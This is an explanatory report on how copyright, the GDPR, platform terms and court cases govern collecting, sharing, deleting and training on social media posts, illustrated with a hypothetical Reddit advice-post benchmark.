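# Consent, deletion and platform terms in datasets built from social media posts

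## Who owns a post and how it ends up in a dataset

Researchers and companies that build artificial intelligence systems collect large numbers of social media posts into training sets, from which a model learns, and benchmarks, which are fixed tests for comparing models. Users mostly write their posts for other readers of the site, and many later delete them. Deleting a post removes it from the site but leaves any copy that someone else has already made. Dataset builders therefore have to work out what the site's terms and the law allow, and what to do about posts that users have since withdrawn.

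In a hypothetical case, a researcher at a European university wants to test how well language models recognise what kind of help a person is asking for. She collects 40,000 posts from advice subreddits, which are topic forums on Reddit where people usually write under made-up names. She labels each post as a money, work, family or health problem. In one post, a user called quiet_heron asks whether he should stop lending money to his sister, who drinks.

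The benchmark's builder must decide what to give other researchers who want to use it. She could publish a raw archive of the posts, with their text, authors and dates. She could instead publish only her labels and the post identifiers, the codes Reddit assigns to each post. Other researchers would then fetch the current text from Reddit, a step they call hydration, but would get nothing for posts that were no longer available. Or she could keep the data private and publish only the models' scores, which nobody else could then check.

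### From the forum to the dataset

When quiet_heron submits his post, Reddit stores it with an identifier, his username, the time and the forum, and shows it to anyone with a browser. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that the site held a billion posts and 16 billion comments by the end of 2023.

A program can collect the post through Reddit's API, the official channel, under terms that the developer has accepted. It requests, for example, the most popular posts in one forum, and Reddit's servers return a structured record for each. A program that scrapes instead loads the web pages as a reader's browser would and copies the text. Scraping without prior written consent breaches the User Agreement that Reddit (2024) filed with California's attorney general, though Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, has complained that AI companies do it anyway. A large company can also buy access. Google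 agreed to pay $60 million a year for Reddit content to train its models, according to a Reuters report that 404 Media relayed. The builder of the 40,000-post benchmark can't afford such a deal and uses the API.

A post in a training set helps shape a model. The training program cuts the text into short pieces, has the model predict each piece from those before it, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers after each batch of predictions to improve similar ones. A single post among billions changes those numbers very little. Once training ends, the model runs without the dataset. If a tenth of the posts disappeared before the next training run, the new model would probably perform much the same.

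When posts disappear from a benchmark, new scores can't be compared with old ones, because two scores are comparable only when both models were tested on the same posts. Suppose model A labels 30,000 of the 40,000 posts correctly and scores 75%. A year later 4,000 posts have gone, and another team tests model B on the remaining 36,000. It gets 27,900 right, or 77.5%, and appears to be the better model. But if the missing posts were hard ones, and A had labelled only 1,000 of them correctly, then A's score on the remaining posts is 29,000 out of 36,000, or 80.6%, which is higher than B's.

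The same posts can also appear in both kinds of dataset, which makes the test less reliable in another way. In *German Text Embedding Clustering Benchmark*, Wehrli, Arnrich and Irrgang (2024) tested models on about 40,000 German Reddit posts and released only the identifiers. They suspected that one family of models did well on these posts because its fine-tuning data included Reddit.

### What "user-owned" means

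Researchers often describe social media posts as user-owned, which is normally correct as far as copyright is concerned. A person who writes a sufficiently original text owns the copyright from the moment of writing, and publishing the text on a website does not transfer that copyright to the website. Instead, the author gives the platform a licence, which is permission to use the text.

Reddit's agreement shows how broad that permission can be. The California Attorney General's *AB 587* page describes a 2022 state law that requires social media companies to file reports on their terms of service twice a year and the attorney general to publish them. The version in Reddit's filing took effect on 16 September 2024 and covers users in the United States and most of the world, but not those in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland. Under section 5, users keep any ownership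 rights they have in their content but grant Reddit a "worldwide, royalty-free, perpetual, irrevocable, non-exclusive, transferable, and sublicensable license" to copy, modify, distribute and display it, along with the username attached to it.

Most of those adjectives favour Reddit. The licence is sublicensable, so Reddit can pass its permission on to a partner company without asking the author. It is also perpetual and irrevocable, so the author cannot withdraw it. Under section 17, a user who deletes their account ends the agreement, but section 5, including the licence, stays in force. The user also waives any claim to attribution. In the 2024 revision, Reddit added training AI models as an example of what the licence includes, which implies that Reddit believed the older wording already covered it.

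The license is non-exclusive, so if quiet_heron had agreed to these terms, he could still sell his post to a magazine or let the researcher reprint it without Reddit's permission.

He does own the post, therefore, but his ownership gives him less power against Reddit than against strangers. The licence covers Reddit and anyone Reddit authorises, which does not include a researcher who merely finds the post on a public page. She needs permission from him or Reddit, or an exception in copyright law, to republish his words. Wehrli and colleagues treat ownership as the reason users may delete what they wrote, but the connection is looser than that, since an owner who has granted an irrevocable licence cannot recall the copies made under it. In practice, users can delete their posts because Reddit provides a delete button and some users have data protection rights.

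### Copyright, contract and data protection

Different parties can have a claim on the same post, and the benchmark's builder has to satisfy each of them separately. The author has copyright, which covers copying and publishing his wording. The platform has a contract with each user and with each developer who takes data through the API. The people the post is about have data protection rights, whether or not they wrote it. Here those people are quiet_heron and his sister, who may never have opened a Reddit account.

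If quiet_heron tells the researcher in writing that she can use his post as she likes, that settles the copyright. But she is still bound by the terms she accepted when she signed up for the API, and his sister has not agreed to anything. A licence from Reddit would deal with the contract and perhaps, through the sublicence, the copyright, but it would not supply the sister's consent. If the post had read only "Stop lending her money," those four words would probably be too few for copyright to exist, but they could still be information about the sister.

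A platform's terms do not exempt it from data protection law. Reddit's terms bar children under 13, but the British data protection regulator, the ICO, found large numbers of them on the site. In February 2026 it fined the company £14.47 million for using children's personal information unlawfully, according to the law firm Willkie's *ICO fines Reddit £14.47 million for failing to protect children's data* (2026). A dataset builder who relies on the same age limit has little basis for assuming that everyone whose posts she collects is an adult.

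### Why a public post under a made-up name can be personal data

The European Union's main data protection law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person" (reproduced in CNPD's *CHAPTER I*), with no exception for information that is already public. The duties fall mainly on the controller, who decides why and how the data is processed (summarised in ISW Legal's *Article 4 — Definitions*). Reddit is a controller for its own copy of the post. The researcher, or more likely her university, becomes a controller for the copy in the benchmark, because she chose to collect it and chose the purpose. Working outside Europe would not necessarily free her from the GDPR, which also applies to controllers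 elsewhere who monitor the behaviour of people in the Union.

Whether quiet_heron's post counts as personal data turns on two questions: does it relate to him, and can anyone identify him?

In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) that a personal opinion, as an expression of someone's thinking, is necessarily closely linked to that person. Nobody has to study its content, purpose or effects to establish the link. The case concerned an EU body that deals with failing banks. It had invited comments from the former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, replaced their names with codes, and passed some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte. Forum posts consist largely of opinions, so the ruling makes it easy to answer whether they relate to the people who wrote them.

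Identification is harder to judge. A commentary on the legal news site Mondaq summarises the test as covering all the means someone is reasonably likely to use, given their cost, the time required and the available technology. In the Banco Popular case, the court accepted that data with names removed may be personal for the body that holds the key but not for an outsider who has no realistic way to identify anyone. It also held that the duty to tell people where their data will go depends on the controller's own position at the time of collection. The case arose under a parallel regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way. On this reasoning, if the researcher could identify the people who wrote the posts when she collected them, she still has that duty after deleting the usernames.

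A made-up username does less to prevent identification than its owner may think. Pseudonymisation under the GDPR requires the information needed to identify a person to be kept separate from the data and protected by technical and organisational safeguards. For a Reddit user, much of that information may be in their other posts, one click away. Replacing "quiet_heron" with a random number also helps little if the text stays searchable. In *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts*, Reagle (2023) describes his earlier test of 19 research reports in which researchers said they had disguised their quotations from Reddit. He traced sources from 11 of them.

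Finding the original post gives a username, not a legal name, but linking the two now takes little effort. Lermen and Carlini (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, gave a language model internet access and the pseudonymous profiles of users of Hacker News, a technology forum. It re-identified users with high precision, a task that would take a human investigator hours. In separate tests, they matched accounts across Reddit's film forums. One of their datasets covered people whose Hacker News profiles mentioned other platforms, and these people are perhaps less guarded than someone who opens an account to ask a single embarrassing question. Still, the legal test for personal data considers cost and available technology, so more pseudonymous posts meet it as identification becomes cheaper.

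In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing that definition so that data need not count as personal merely because somebody could use it to identify an individual. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* on 22 October 2026 that the member states had rejected the change in their negotiating position and that the European Parliament had yet to settle its own.

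### Deletion, removal and erasure

Deletion means that an author takes down their own post or whole account. Removal means that the platform or a forum's moderators, who on Reddit are volunteers, take down a post. Erasure is a legal right, under Article 17 of the GDPR, to have a controller delete personal data, and a person can assert it against the benchmark's builder as well as against Reddit.

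Reagle took the first 1,000 posts from March 2022 in each of three large advice forums and checked in August how many had been deleted or removed.

| Forum | Deleted by the author | Removed by moderators or Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| r/Advice | 47.4% | 42.8% |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 43.1% | 78.4% |
| r/relationship_advice | 53.7% | 48.0% |

The two figures for r/AmItheAsshole add up to more than 100%, so some posts there were both deleted and removed. Advice forums are also unusual, since authors in a group of technology forums had deleted only about 20% of their posts. The numbers are four years old, and removals in particular had risen steeply since 2018, so they are a poor guide to today's rates.

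A removal is little evidence of what the author wanted. The moderators of r/relationship_advice, for instance, had a program that took down posts that became too popular. A deletion does reflect the author's wish, but the text may remain even on the forum itself. On r/AmItheAsshole, another program immediately copied each new post into a comment, without the author's name, so that readers could still follow the discussion if the author deleted the post.

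Most deletions came within the first day or week, and by the fortieth day there were only a few a day. The number of since-deleted posts in a dataset therefore depends heavily on when the researcher collects them. If she had gathered her 40,000 posts from these forums within minutes of their appearance, then at the average 2022 rate of 48%, users would have deleted about 19,000 of them within about five months. If she had waited six weeks, she would never have collected most of those 19,000.

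## What platform terms allow a dataset builder to collect, share and train on

A researcher who collects posts through a platform's API accepts terms that limit how many posts she can collect and what she can share. The terms may also prohibit training a model on the posts, and they can require her to act when a post is no longer available.

X, formerly Twitter, has detailed rules on all of this. Suppose the researcher builds a second benchmark there, again of 40,000 posts.

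### What X lets developers share

X's Developer Agreement, last updated on 17 October 2025, prohibits developers from redistributing X's content unless the agreement expressly allows it (X, 2025). The main permission is in X's *Developer Policy*, which is part of the same contract. With few exceptions, anyone who gives X content to third parties "may only distribute Post IDs, Direct Message IDs, and/or User IDs". The researcher could therefore publish a file of 40,000 post IDs with a label beside each. Another researcher would then "hydrate" the posts by using the IDs to retrieve them from X.

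A file containing only post IDs is still subject to X's contract, because X's definition of its content includes those IDs. Everyone who receives the file must first agree to X's Terms of Service, Privacy Policy, Developer Agreement and Developer Policy, and an open download link doesn't ensure that they do. X can end the researcher's contract for any reason, and she must then delete the IDs as well as any text.

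X also caps how many Post IDs a developer may share without its written permission, at 1,500,000 per entity in any 30-day period. People at the same company or university count as one entity. The 40,000-post benchmark is well under the limit, but library collections can be much larger. GW Libraries' *Implications of changes in Twitter's Developer Policy* lists a collection of 6 million tweets about the US government. The library could send those identifiers to one company in four batches of 1.5 million, 30 days apart. Its 280 million tweets about the 2016 election would need 187 batches, which would take more than 15 years.

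The company would then have to pay for hydration. NetLab UFRJ, a research group at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, audited access to the platform in *X/Twitter* and found that X charged $200 a month for up to 15,000 posts and $5,000 a month for up to a million. Under those plans, hydrating 6 million posts would take six months and cost $30,000, so the pricing would delay the company longer than the quota would. Hydrating the 40,000-post benchmark would take three months and cost $600. X added a pay-per-use option in 2026, after the audit, which NetLab UFRJ thought might cost some users even more.

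### Posts that change or disappear

If the researcher stores the text on her own computer, she has to make sure it continues to match what is on X. She must delete her copy of a post when the user deletes the post or makes the account private, or when X takes the post down or suspends the account. If a user removes the location from a post, the researcher must remove it from her copy too.

The deadline is less clear. The policy requires her to act "as soon as reasonably possible", or within 24 hours of a request from X or the account's owner. If nobody makes a request, she might argue that a monthly check is reasonable. But X's summary page for developers gives a 24-hour deadline for content that X has suspended or removed, and does not mention a request. Fetching every post again each day to be sure of meeting that deadline would take 1.2 million retrievals a month, more than the $5,000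 plan allowed.

When a dataset builder's contract with X ends, she has to delete everything permanently and, if X asks, send evidence such as screenshots within ten business days. X may also audit her records, normally no more than once a year.

### Training models and labelling people

In the same agreement, X forbids developers to use its content "to fine-tune or train a foundation or frontier model". A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other developers adapt to particular tasks, and a frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. X's list of definitions includes neither term. X exempts only Grok, its own corporate group's model, on its page about restricted uses.

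Testing a finished model on the benchmark isn't training, so this clause shouldn't stop the researcher from comparing models. It probably does stop her from building a classifier in the usual way, by fine-tuning an existing foundation model on a few thousand labelled posts. The agreement's wording doesn't cover a small classifier trained from scratch, but on the summary page X prohibits all machine-learning training except Grok's. Anyone who receives her identifiers takes on the same restrictions.

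Vidonne, a contributor to Open Terms Archive, which records changes in platforms' terms, noted the ban in *X ban using its content or API to fine-tune or train large* (2025). She thought X was probably protecting the commercial value of its posts. The exception for Grok supports her view, because if X had only wanted to keep users' words out of AI models, it would have applied the ban to its own model too.

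Even if the researcher follows X's sharing rule by releasing post identifiers without the text, her labels could break its rule on sensitive information. X tells developers never to infer or store sensitive information about a user, including health and "negative financial status or condition". If she publishes a post identifier beside the label "health problem", anyone who hydrates the post can connect an account with a health inference. X permits aggregate analysis that stores no identifiers, but her benchmark needs them. She could argue that the label describes the post's topic, which may be somebody else's illness. That would be a fair point for many posts, but it is weaker when a post begins with the author's own diagnosis.

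Builders of benchmarks for detecting spam or abuse also need X's express written permission to publish research aimed at identifying content that violates its policies.

### Where X's own pages disagree

Anyone sharing a dataset most needs to know how much full text they can give a colleague and how many identifiers an academic can share. X states different limits for both on different pages.

| | Developer Policy | Restricted-uses page | Summary page |
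|---|---|---|---|
| Full posts per recipient per day | 500 | 50,000, not for public posting | 50,000 |
| Identifiers from academics, for non-commercial research | Only for research X has approved in writing, or its peer review or validation | Unlimited | Contact X |

Suppose a colleague asks the researcher for all 40,000 posts as spreadsheets. Sending them would take 80 days under a limit of 500 posts a day, or one day under a limit of 50,000. She can't choose the higher limit, because the Developer Agreement makes both the policy and the restricted-use rules binding, and the clause that lists them gives neither precedence.

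The restricted-uses page is probably out of date. GW Libraries found the 50,000 figure in Twitter's policy from before June 2017, and *An Exploratory Study of Tweets about the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron Variant* (2022) quotes the unlimited academic allowance from the company's guidelines. The Developer Policy's sentence about academics is also unclear. It may mean that they need approval for any sharing, which would leave them worse off than other developers, or only for sharing beyond the general cap.

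A careful builder follows the stricter rule wherever the pages conflict. Here, the researcher would release identifiers and no text. First, she would tell X how many posts she has and what they are for, and ask for approval in writing. She would put the file behind a form on which recipients accept X's terms and name their institution, so she can count how many identifiers each one has received. If X never replied, she could more easily defend giving the file to a journal's reviewers than posting it publicly, because the policy mentions peer review. She would also save dated copies of every page she relied on, because X can change the policy without notice.

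### How Twitter's sharing rule changed

Researchers who kept no copies of Twitter's rules on redistributing tweets can now look them up. For *An archive and corpus of Twitter/X's policies for Tweet redistribution 2006-2023* (2025), Golland, Recker and Schwalbach searched the Internet Archive for every such document in force between 2006 and November 2023.

*Tracing the Erratic Evolution of Twitter's Terms of Service for API Access* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a talk on how those terms changed, given by Watteler and Schwalbach, two members of the same project. The early terms were very permissive. By 2010, Twitter allowed no sharing without its prior written approval, and from 2014 it let people share tweet identifiers. According to *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets* (2017), the first Twitter dataset to consist only of identifiers came earlier, from the 2011 round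 of TREC, an American series of tests for search systems. The TREC organisers presumably had Twitter's permission.

Twitter announced the cap of 1.5 million identifiers on 17 May 2017, to take effect on 18 June. It also planned to require its written permission for anyone to distribute identifiers so that others could store and analyse tweets for more than 30 days. Most long-term studies would then have depended on Twitter's consent. GW Libraries objected that the sites where researchers post files of identifiers, including GitHub and Dataverse, could not limit how many each person received. On 22 May, Twitter exempted researchers at institutions accredited by a member of the Council for Higher Education Accreditation, an American association. They could go on sharing unlimited identifiers for non-commercial research.

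By 2022, the exemption covered anyone sharing identifiers on behalf of an academic institution. X's current Developer Policy drops the word "unlimited", adds a requirement for written approval and reduces the daily allowance of full posts from 50,000 to 500. It no longer includes the 30-day limit on storage and analysis.

Golland, Watteler and colleagues (2026), in *From (almost) open to heavily restricted data access*, found that the terms grew longer and more complicated while their strictness varied. They also found that even Twitter's past terms did not usually cover sharing full posts, so a researcher with an old folder of tweets can't count on an earlier, more generous rule to publish the text. They consider hydration no longer feasible. At the auditors' prices, that is true of the 280 million election tweets, which would cost $1.4 million and take 23 years to hydrate on the $5,000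 plan, but hydrating 40,000 posts is still feasible.

It can also be hard to decide which version of a rule applies to old data. Golland, Recker and Schwalbach built their archive so that researchers could find the terms in force when they collected their tweets. Under X's current agreement, changes are not retroactive, but the latest version governs any use of X's content, and continued use counts as acceptance. Someone who collected tweets in 2021 and still uses the API would struggle to rely on the 2021 rule for a release today, though someone who stopped using X's services before the rule changed has a better case.

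### Reddit since June 2023

Reddit announced in April 2023 that it would charge for heavier use of its API and that new rules would take effect on 19 June (Fortune, 2023). The old rules did not mention machine learning. According to The Decoder's *Reddit ends its role as a free AI training data goldmine*, the new ones barred developers from training models on users' content "without the express permission of rightsholders".

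For the post about lending money, that means quiet_heron, but his permission would not be enough. *PETLP*, a guide to handling social media data lawfully (Oh, Vrakas and colleagues, 2025), reproduces later provisions that also require Reddit's consent. Under the Developer Terms of September 2024, nobody may use Reddit's data to train AI models without the company's permission. Reddit's developer wiki extends this to "any model training", which is broader than X's ban on training foundation and frontier models.

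In its wiki, Reddit allows non-commercial academic research as long as nobody redistributes its data or anything derived from it, including trained models. Researchers can publish their findings if they credit Reddit and anonymise the information. The ban on redistributing trained models implies that researchers may train them, but the same wiki requires explicit consent for any training. A researcher who wants to fine-tune a model on Reddit posts would be wise to ask first.

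A dataset builder also needs to know whether a post identifier counts as Reddit's data. X's definitions settle this question for X, but the Reddit provisions that Oh and colleagues reproduce do not settle it for Reddit. Researchers have handled it differently. *Understanding Help Seeking for Digital Privacy, Safety, and Security on Reddit* (2026), a study of 4 million posts, took Reddit's terms to rule out sharing the posts' content and released web addresses with annotations. *Reclassification Is All You Missed* (2026), which concerns people whose genetic test results may need reinterpreting, plans to withhold the identifiers as well. It will release its labels without links to individual posts, along with its code and 6,940 synthetic posts.

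Withholding identifiers protects patients better, but it prevents outsiders from checking a label against the post it describes. It would also make the advice benchmark unusable, because nobody can test a model on labels alone. The researcher would have to publish identifiers, as Wehrli and colleagues did for their German benchmark, and she would be safer if Reddit agreed in writing.

Reddit's API was once open to anyone, but the company now grants access case by case, according to *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025). NetLab UFRJ's *Reddit* found that non-commercial research access was free and allowed 100 requests a minute. At one post per request, another team could retrieve the 40,000-post benchmark from its post IDs in under seven hours, compared with three months and $600 on X.

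Finding a representative set of posts is harder. The auditors searched for "brexit" twice, changing only how the API sorted the results, and the two searches returned different numbers of posts with little overlap. A builder who relies on search can't tell which posts she has missed. The auditors also collected a forum's new posts as they appeared, and got more than 10,000 in two hours but none from before they started. That method gives a fuller sample, but it also picks up the many posts that users will delete within days.

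Most researchers can't scrape Reddit's pages instead of using its API, because Reddit's robots.txt, the file that lists which parts of a website automated programs may visit, bars them from the whole site. Many used to rely on Pushshift, an outside service with a searchable archive of Reddit posts. Reddit took action against Pushshift in 2023, and copies of the archive now circulate through file-sharing networks. Oh and colleagues describe the legal status of these copies as dubious. Whether Reddit's terms bind someone who only downloads a copy is a separate question for the courts.

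In May 2024, Reddit barred companies that license its data from using posts or comments that users have deleted, according to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Unveils Public Content Policy as License Deals Expand* (2024). Licensees must also respect Reddit's own removals of posts that broke its content policy, according to a passage quoted in *Reddit's Partner Policies, Applicable to 'A.I.' Licensees, Prohibits Using Deleted Posts*, on the technology blog Pixel Envy. The blog's writer asked whether anyone could really separate a deleted post from a model that had already trained on it. Reddit's CEO, Steve Huffman, told Axios in *Reddit CEO* (2024) that businesses must agree not to archive deleted content, and that researchers might get free access, with guardrails. These rules concern licensees, but an academic who kept deleted posts would have a hard time defending that to the users who deleted them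 on the grounds that she hadn't paid for the data.

Accounts of Reddit's special programme for academics conflict. *Ethical Approaches to Working with Reddit Data* (Bruns, 2025) reports a conference talk in which Ari Stillman said the promised programme had failed to materialise. OpenMined, a non-profit that is building the programme with Reddit, describes a trial with dozens of researchers in an undated post, *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program is Growing!*. Both accounts could be right, since a trial of that size would exclude most people who study Reddit. The partners plan what OpenMined calls "secure environments for research computation". These would suit a study of Reddit better than they would suit a public benchmark, whose users need the posts on their own machines.

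### Meta, TikTok and YouTube

Other platforms have narrowed access too. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Access* (2025), a proposed standard for research access to public posts, objects that companies restrict researchers while earning more from the same public data, including from AI training. The rules do protect some users, for example through Reddit's requirement to respect deletions. But a licensee can pay for access that an independent researcher can't get, and users have no more say over a licensee's use of their posts than over a researcher's.

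NetLab UFRJ's index *Data Not Found* covers 15 platforms in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Brazil, and finds that transparency is still the exception. The Political Communication Report (2026), discussing the same index, says access has recently deteriorated across the board, with Brazil worst off.

In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed researchers and journalists how public posts were spreading. Meta had already introduced the Meta Content Library, where approved researchers do much of their analysis in a controlled online environment. They can export their results, but they can't release a public dataset of posts that must stay in that environment.

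Users' consent does not necessarily satisfy a platform's terms. Volunteers agreed to install Ad Observer, a browser extension that New York University researchers used to collect the advertisements the volunteers saw on Facebook. Meta still shut down the researchers' accounts for breaking its terms, as Oh and colleagues recount.

TikTok and YouTube have limited how long data can be stored without being refreshed. When TikTok opened its Research API in 2023, it required researchers to refresh their data at least every 15 days and delete whatever the API no longer returned. YouTube's general developer policies have let developers store most API data for up to 30 days before refreshing or deleting it. Both companies revise their terms, so a dataset builder needs to check the current limits before collecting data.

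TikTok's timetable is easier to follow than X's "as soon as reasonably possible". If a TikTok user deletes a video the day after a researcher refreshes her data, the record stays in her files for about two more weeks, and she knows exactly when she must delete it. But the timetable also prevents her from keeping a fixed copy of the data for later comparisons.

### Access under the EU's Digital Services Act

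European researchers may be able to get platform data without relying on a company's goodwill. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires very large services to give qualifying researchers access to data. The European Commission designates these services, which must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections. Researchers can seek publicly accessible data. For other data, they apply to a national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, which vets them and their project.

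X exempts researchers who have data access under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act from the redistribution clause in its Developer Policy, but its Developer Agreement restricts them separately. They may use X's data only for systemic-risk research. They may not share it, or anything derived from it, with anyone outside their approved application, except with the regulator and others whom the Act permits, or where the law requires disclosure. Because X counts identifiers as its content, these researchers can't publish even a list of IDs, which an ordinary developer could.

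Article 40 is therefore of little use for building a public benchmark on X. The advice benchmark probably wouldn't qualify anyway, because sorting requests for help into four topics is not obviously research into systemic risks. For the original Reddit posts, the researcher would also have to check whether the Commission had designated Reddit.

Even an eligible project may be refused access. NetLab UFRJ's auditors applied to X in October 2025 and followed up several times before X refused in December without giving reasons. One application, from a team based partly outside Europe, is not enough to tell how often X refuses. The auditors add that the Commission has fined X for breaking the Act, partly because of delays in handling requests for data from its advertising archive.

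For X and Reddit, whose terms address both sharing and model training, a builder would be working within these limits:

| Platform and user | Collect | Share | Train | When a post disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, ordinary developer | Through the API, mostly for a fee, for a use X has approved | Up to 1.5 million identifiers per recipient in 30 days; 500 full posts per person per day; academics should get written approval | No foundation or frontier model except Grok; the summary page bars all machine-learning training except Grok's | Delete or change stored copies as soon as reasonably possible, and within 24 hours of a request |
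| X, researcher with Article 40 access | Data for research on systemic risks in the EU | Only with people named in the approved application, or where the Act or other law allows | The same ban, and no use outside the risk research | The same duty |
| Reddit, academic researcher | Through the API, free after case-by-case approval | Findings, but no posts or trained models; the position on identifiers is unclear | Only with Reddit's explicit consent | Safest to follow the licensees' rule |
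| Reddit, commercial licensee | Under a negotiated agreement, normally paid | As the agreement allows | With Reddit's permission, on the agreed terms | Stop using posts that users have deleted or that Reddit has removed for breaking its content policy |

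## Whether the terms bind scrapers and people who download the dataset

The researcher accepted X's and Reddit's terms when she signed up for their APIs, so either company could sue her for breaking them. Someone who scrapes public pages without an account, or who only downloads her finished dataset, hasn't clicked to accept those terms. Platforms have tried to enforce their terms against scrapers anyway, and American judges disagree about whether copyright law allows this.

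### Who has accepted the terms

A clickwrap agreement requires users to click a button to accept a site's terms, while a browsewrap agreement is posted on the site and treats any visit as acceptance. Courts enforce clickwrap more readily because the click shows that the user had a chance to read the terms. With browsewrap, the platform usually has to show that the visitor knew or should have known about the terms.

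X tried both arguments against Bright Data, a company that scrapes and sells web data. The law firm ArentFox Schiff explains in *Can You Prevent AI From Scraping Your Website Data?* that Bright Data had an X account, which X treated as acceptance of its ban on scraping. But according to The Hindu, the judge pointed out that X had not alleged that Bright Data used the account to scrape.

In its lawsuit against Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbot, Reddit argued that Anthropic accepted the User Agreement each time its bots opened a page, whether or not they logged in (*Plaintiff's Notice of Motion and Motion to Remand Improperly Removed Action*, 2025).

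Reddit has also argued that its terms apply to companies that get its data indirectly. In October 2025 it sued Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, along with SerpApi and two other companies that it accused of scraping. In its complaint, Reddit (2025) said it had told Perplexity that its ban on commercial use applied however Perplexity obtained the data. Perplexity replied that Reddit could not hold it liable for merely buying scraped data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026). Perplexity's position is closer to ordinary contract law, under which a contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it. Reddit did not sue Perplexity for breach of contract.

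How many people the terms bind therefore depends partly on how the researcher publishes the dataset. If she releases only identifiers, everyone who wants the text has to use the platform's API and accept its terms, as she did. A raw archive lets people read all 40,000 posts without using the platform, although many of them would have accepted the User Agreement when they opened Reddit accounts.

### How copyright law can override a platform's terms

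In the United States, copyright is federal law and contract law is mostly state law. Section 301 of the Copyright Act stops states from creating their own versions of copyright. It preempts, or overrides, a state-law claim if the claim concerns the kind of work that copyright covers and asserts a right equivalent to one that copyright already gives, such as the right to copy or distribute the work. To survive, a claim must require proof of an extra element that makes it different in kind from a claim of copyright infringement.

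Suppose a company copies quiet_heron's post onto its own website. If Reddit sues because the company took the words without paying, its claim closely resembles a copyright claim. If it sues because the company's bots slowed down its servers, it has to prove the slowdown, which would be irrelevant in a copyright case. A broken promise not to copy is harder to classify, because copyright infringement doesn't require a promise, but the promise forbids only copying. Federal appeals courts have split over whether a contract is enough by itself to distinguish the claim from a copyright claim, according to the law firm Skadden (2024).

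Reddit can't sue for copyright infringement instead, because under American law its non-exclusive licence doesn't entitle it to sue infringers. quiet_heron could sue over his post, but if it counts as an American work he would first have to register it with the Copyright Office, and the company might still win by showing that its copying was fair use. Hardly anyone would go to that trouble over a forum post, so when a judge finds a platform's claim preempted, there may be nobody else likely to sue.

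### X Corp. v. Bright Data

X sued Bright Data in 2023, and Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed the whole case on 9 May 2024. He relied on conflict preemption rather than the extra-element test, asking whether enforcing X's terms would obstruct the aims of federal copyright law. This second kind of preemption can defeat a claim even if the claim contains an extra element.

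Judges had rarely used conflict preemption against a website's terms, according to *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog. Its author had urged courts to take this approach and was delighted with the decision. The post adds that conflict preemption let Judge Alsup avoid a series of appellate rulings in which the extra-element test had failed to defeat contract claims.

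Alsup objected that X was trying to stop others from copying posts that belonged to its users. If X succeeded, he wrote, it would "entrench its own private copyright system", as quoted in The Hindu. He also cited an earlier case about scraping LinkedIn. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the appeals court in that case warned of "information monopolies" if platforms could decide who collects public data they do not own.

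X's terms also covered likes, usernames and very short comments, which nobody can copyright. A commentary on JD Supra described it as odd that copyright law could preempt rules about material outside copyright. Alsup reasoned that Congress had meant to leave such material free for everyone, so a company that restricted its use would be undermining the Copyright Act.

The decision strongly favors people who scrape public posts, but X had not alleged that Bright Data harmed its servers or impersonated its users, and another platform could make those claims. Alsup also dismissed the complaint with leave to amend, as Mealey's *Data Scraper Prevails In Spat With X Corp., Judge Finds Copyright Preemption* reported, so X could rewrite it, and an appeal would normally have to wait for a final judgment. One district judge's ruling does not bind another, even in the same court, and two years later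 one of Alsup's colleagues took a different view of Reddit's terms.

### Reddit v. Anthropic

Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court on 4 June 2025, alleging breach of contract, unjust enrichment (profiting unfairly at Reddit's expense), trespass to chattels (here, interfering with Reddit's servers), interference with Reddit's contracts with its users, and unfair competition. Reddit made no copyright claim.

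Part of Reddit's evidence in its lawsuit against Anthropic was a 2021 paper in which Anthropic's researchers described training on Reddit comments. *Reddit sues Anthropic for allegedly sneaking user comments to train Claude AI* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that the researchers named the forums with the best data, including some about relationship advice. In July 2024, Anthropic said it had kept its web crawler off Reddit since mid-May. Reddit alleges that its logs show more than 100,000 visits by Anthropic's bots in the months that followed. Reddit says each visit cost it money because it pays for page delivery by volume. Anthropic said it disagreed with Reddit's claims and would defend itself vigorously.

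The complaint also covers deleted posts. Reddit automatically notifies its licensees when a user deletes something, so that they can delete it too. Anthropic had no licence and got no notices. Reddit alleges that a post someone wrote in a moment of vulnerability and later deleted may therefore stay in Anthropic's servers and models permanently. As support, Reddit quoted Claude's answer that it couldn't tell whether its training data included deleted posts. That answer proves very little, because a chatbot can't inspect its training data. The lack of notices is better evidence, because if Anthropic stored copies of Reddit posts, Reddit wasn't telling it which ones users had deleted.

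Anthropic moved Reddit's lawsuit to federal court on 3 July 2025. A defendant usually can't do that by raising a federal defence, and preemption is usually only a defence. Anthropic therefore argued that four of Reddit's five claims fell under a rarer doctrine, complete preemption, in which federal law displaces a state claim so thoroughly that judges treat the claim as federal from the start.

Anthropic called the dispute a "quintessential" copyright claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* (2025). It argued that Reddit had relabelled the claim as contract and tort because Reddit did not own the posts. Reddit replied by analogy that whether Anthropic may steal books from a bookshop is a separate question from whether it may train on books it obtained lawfully.

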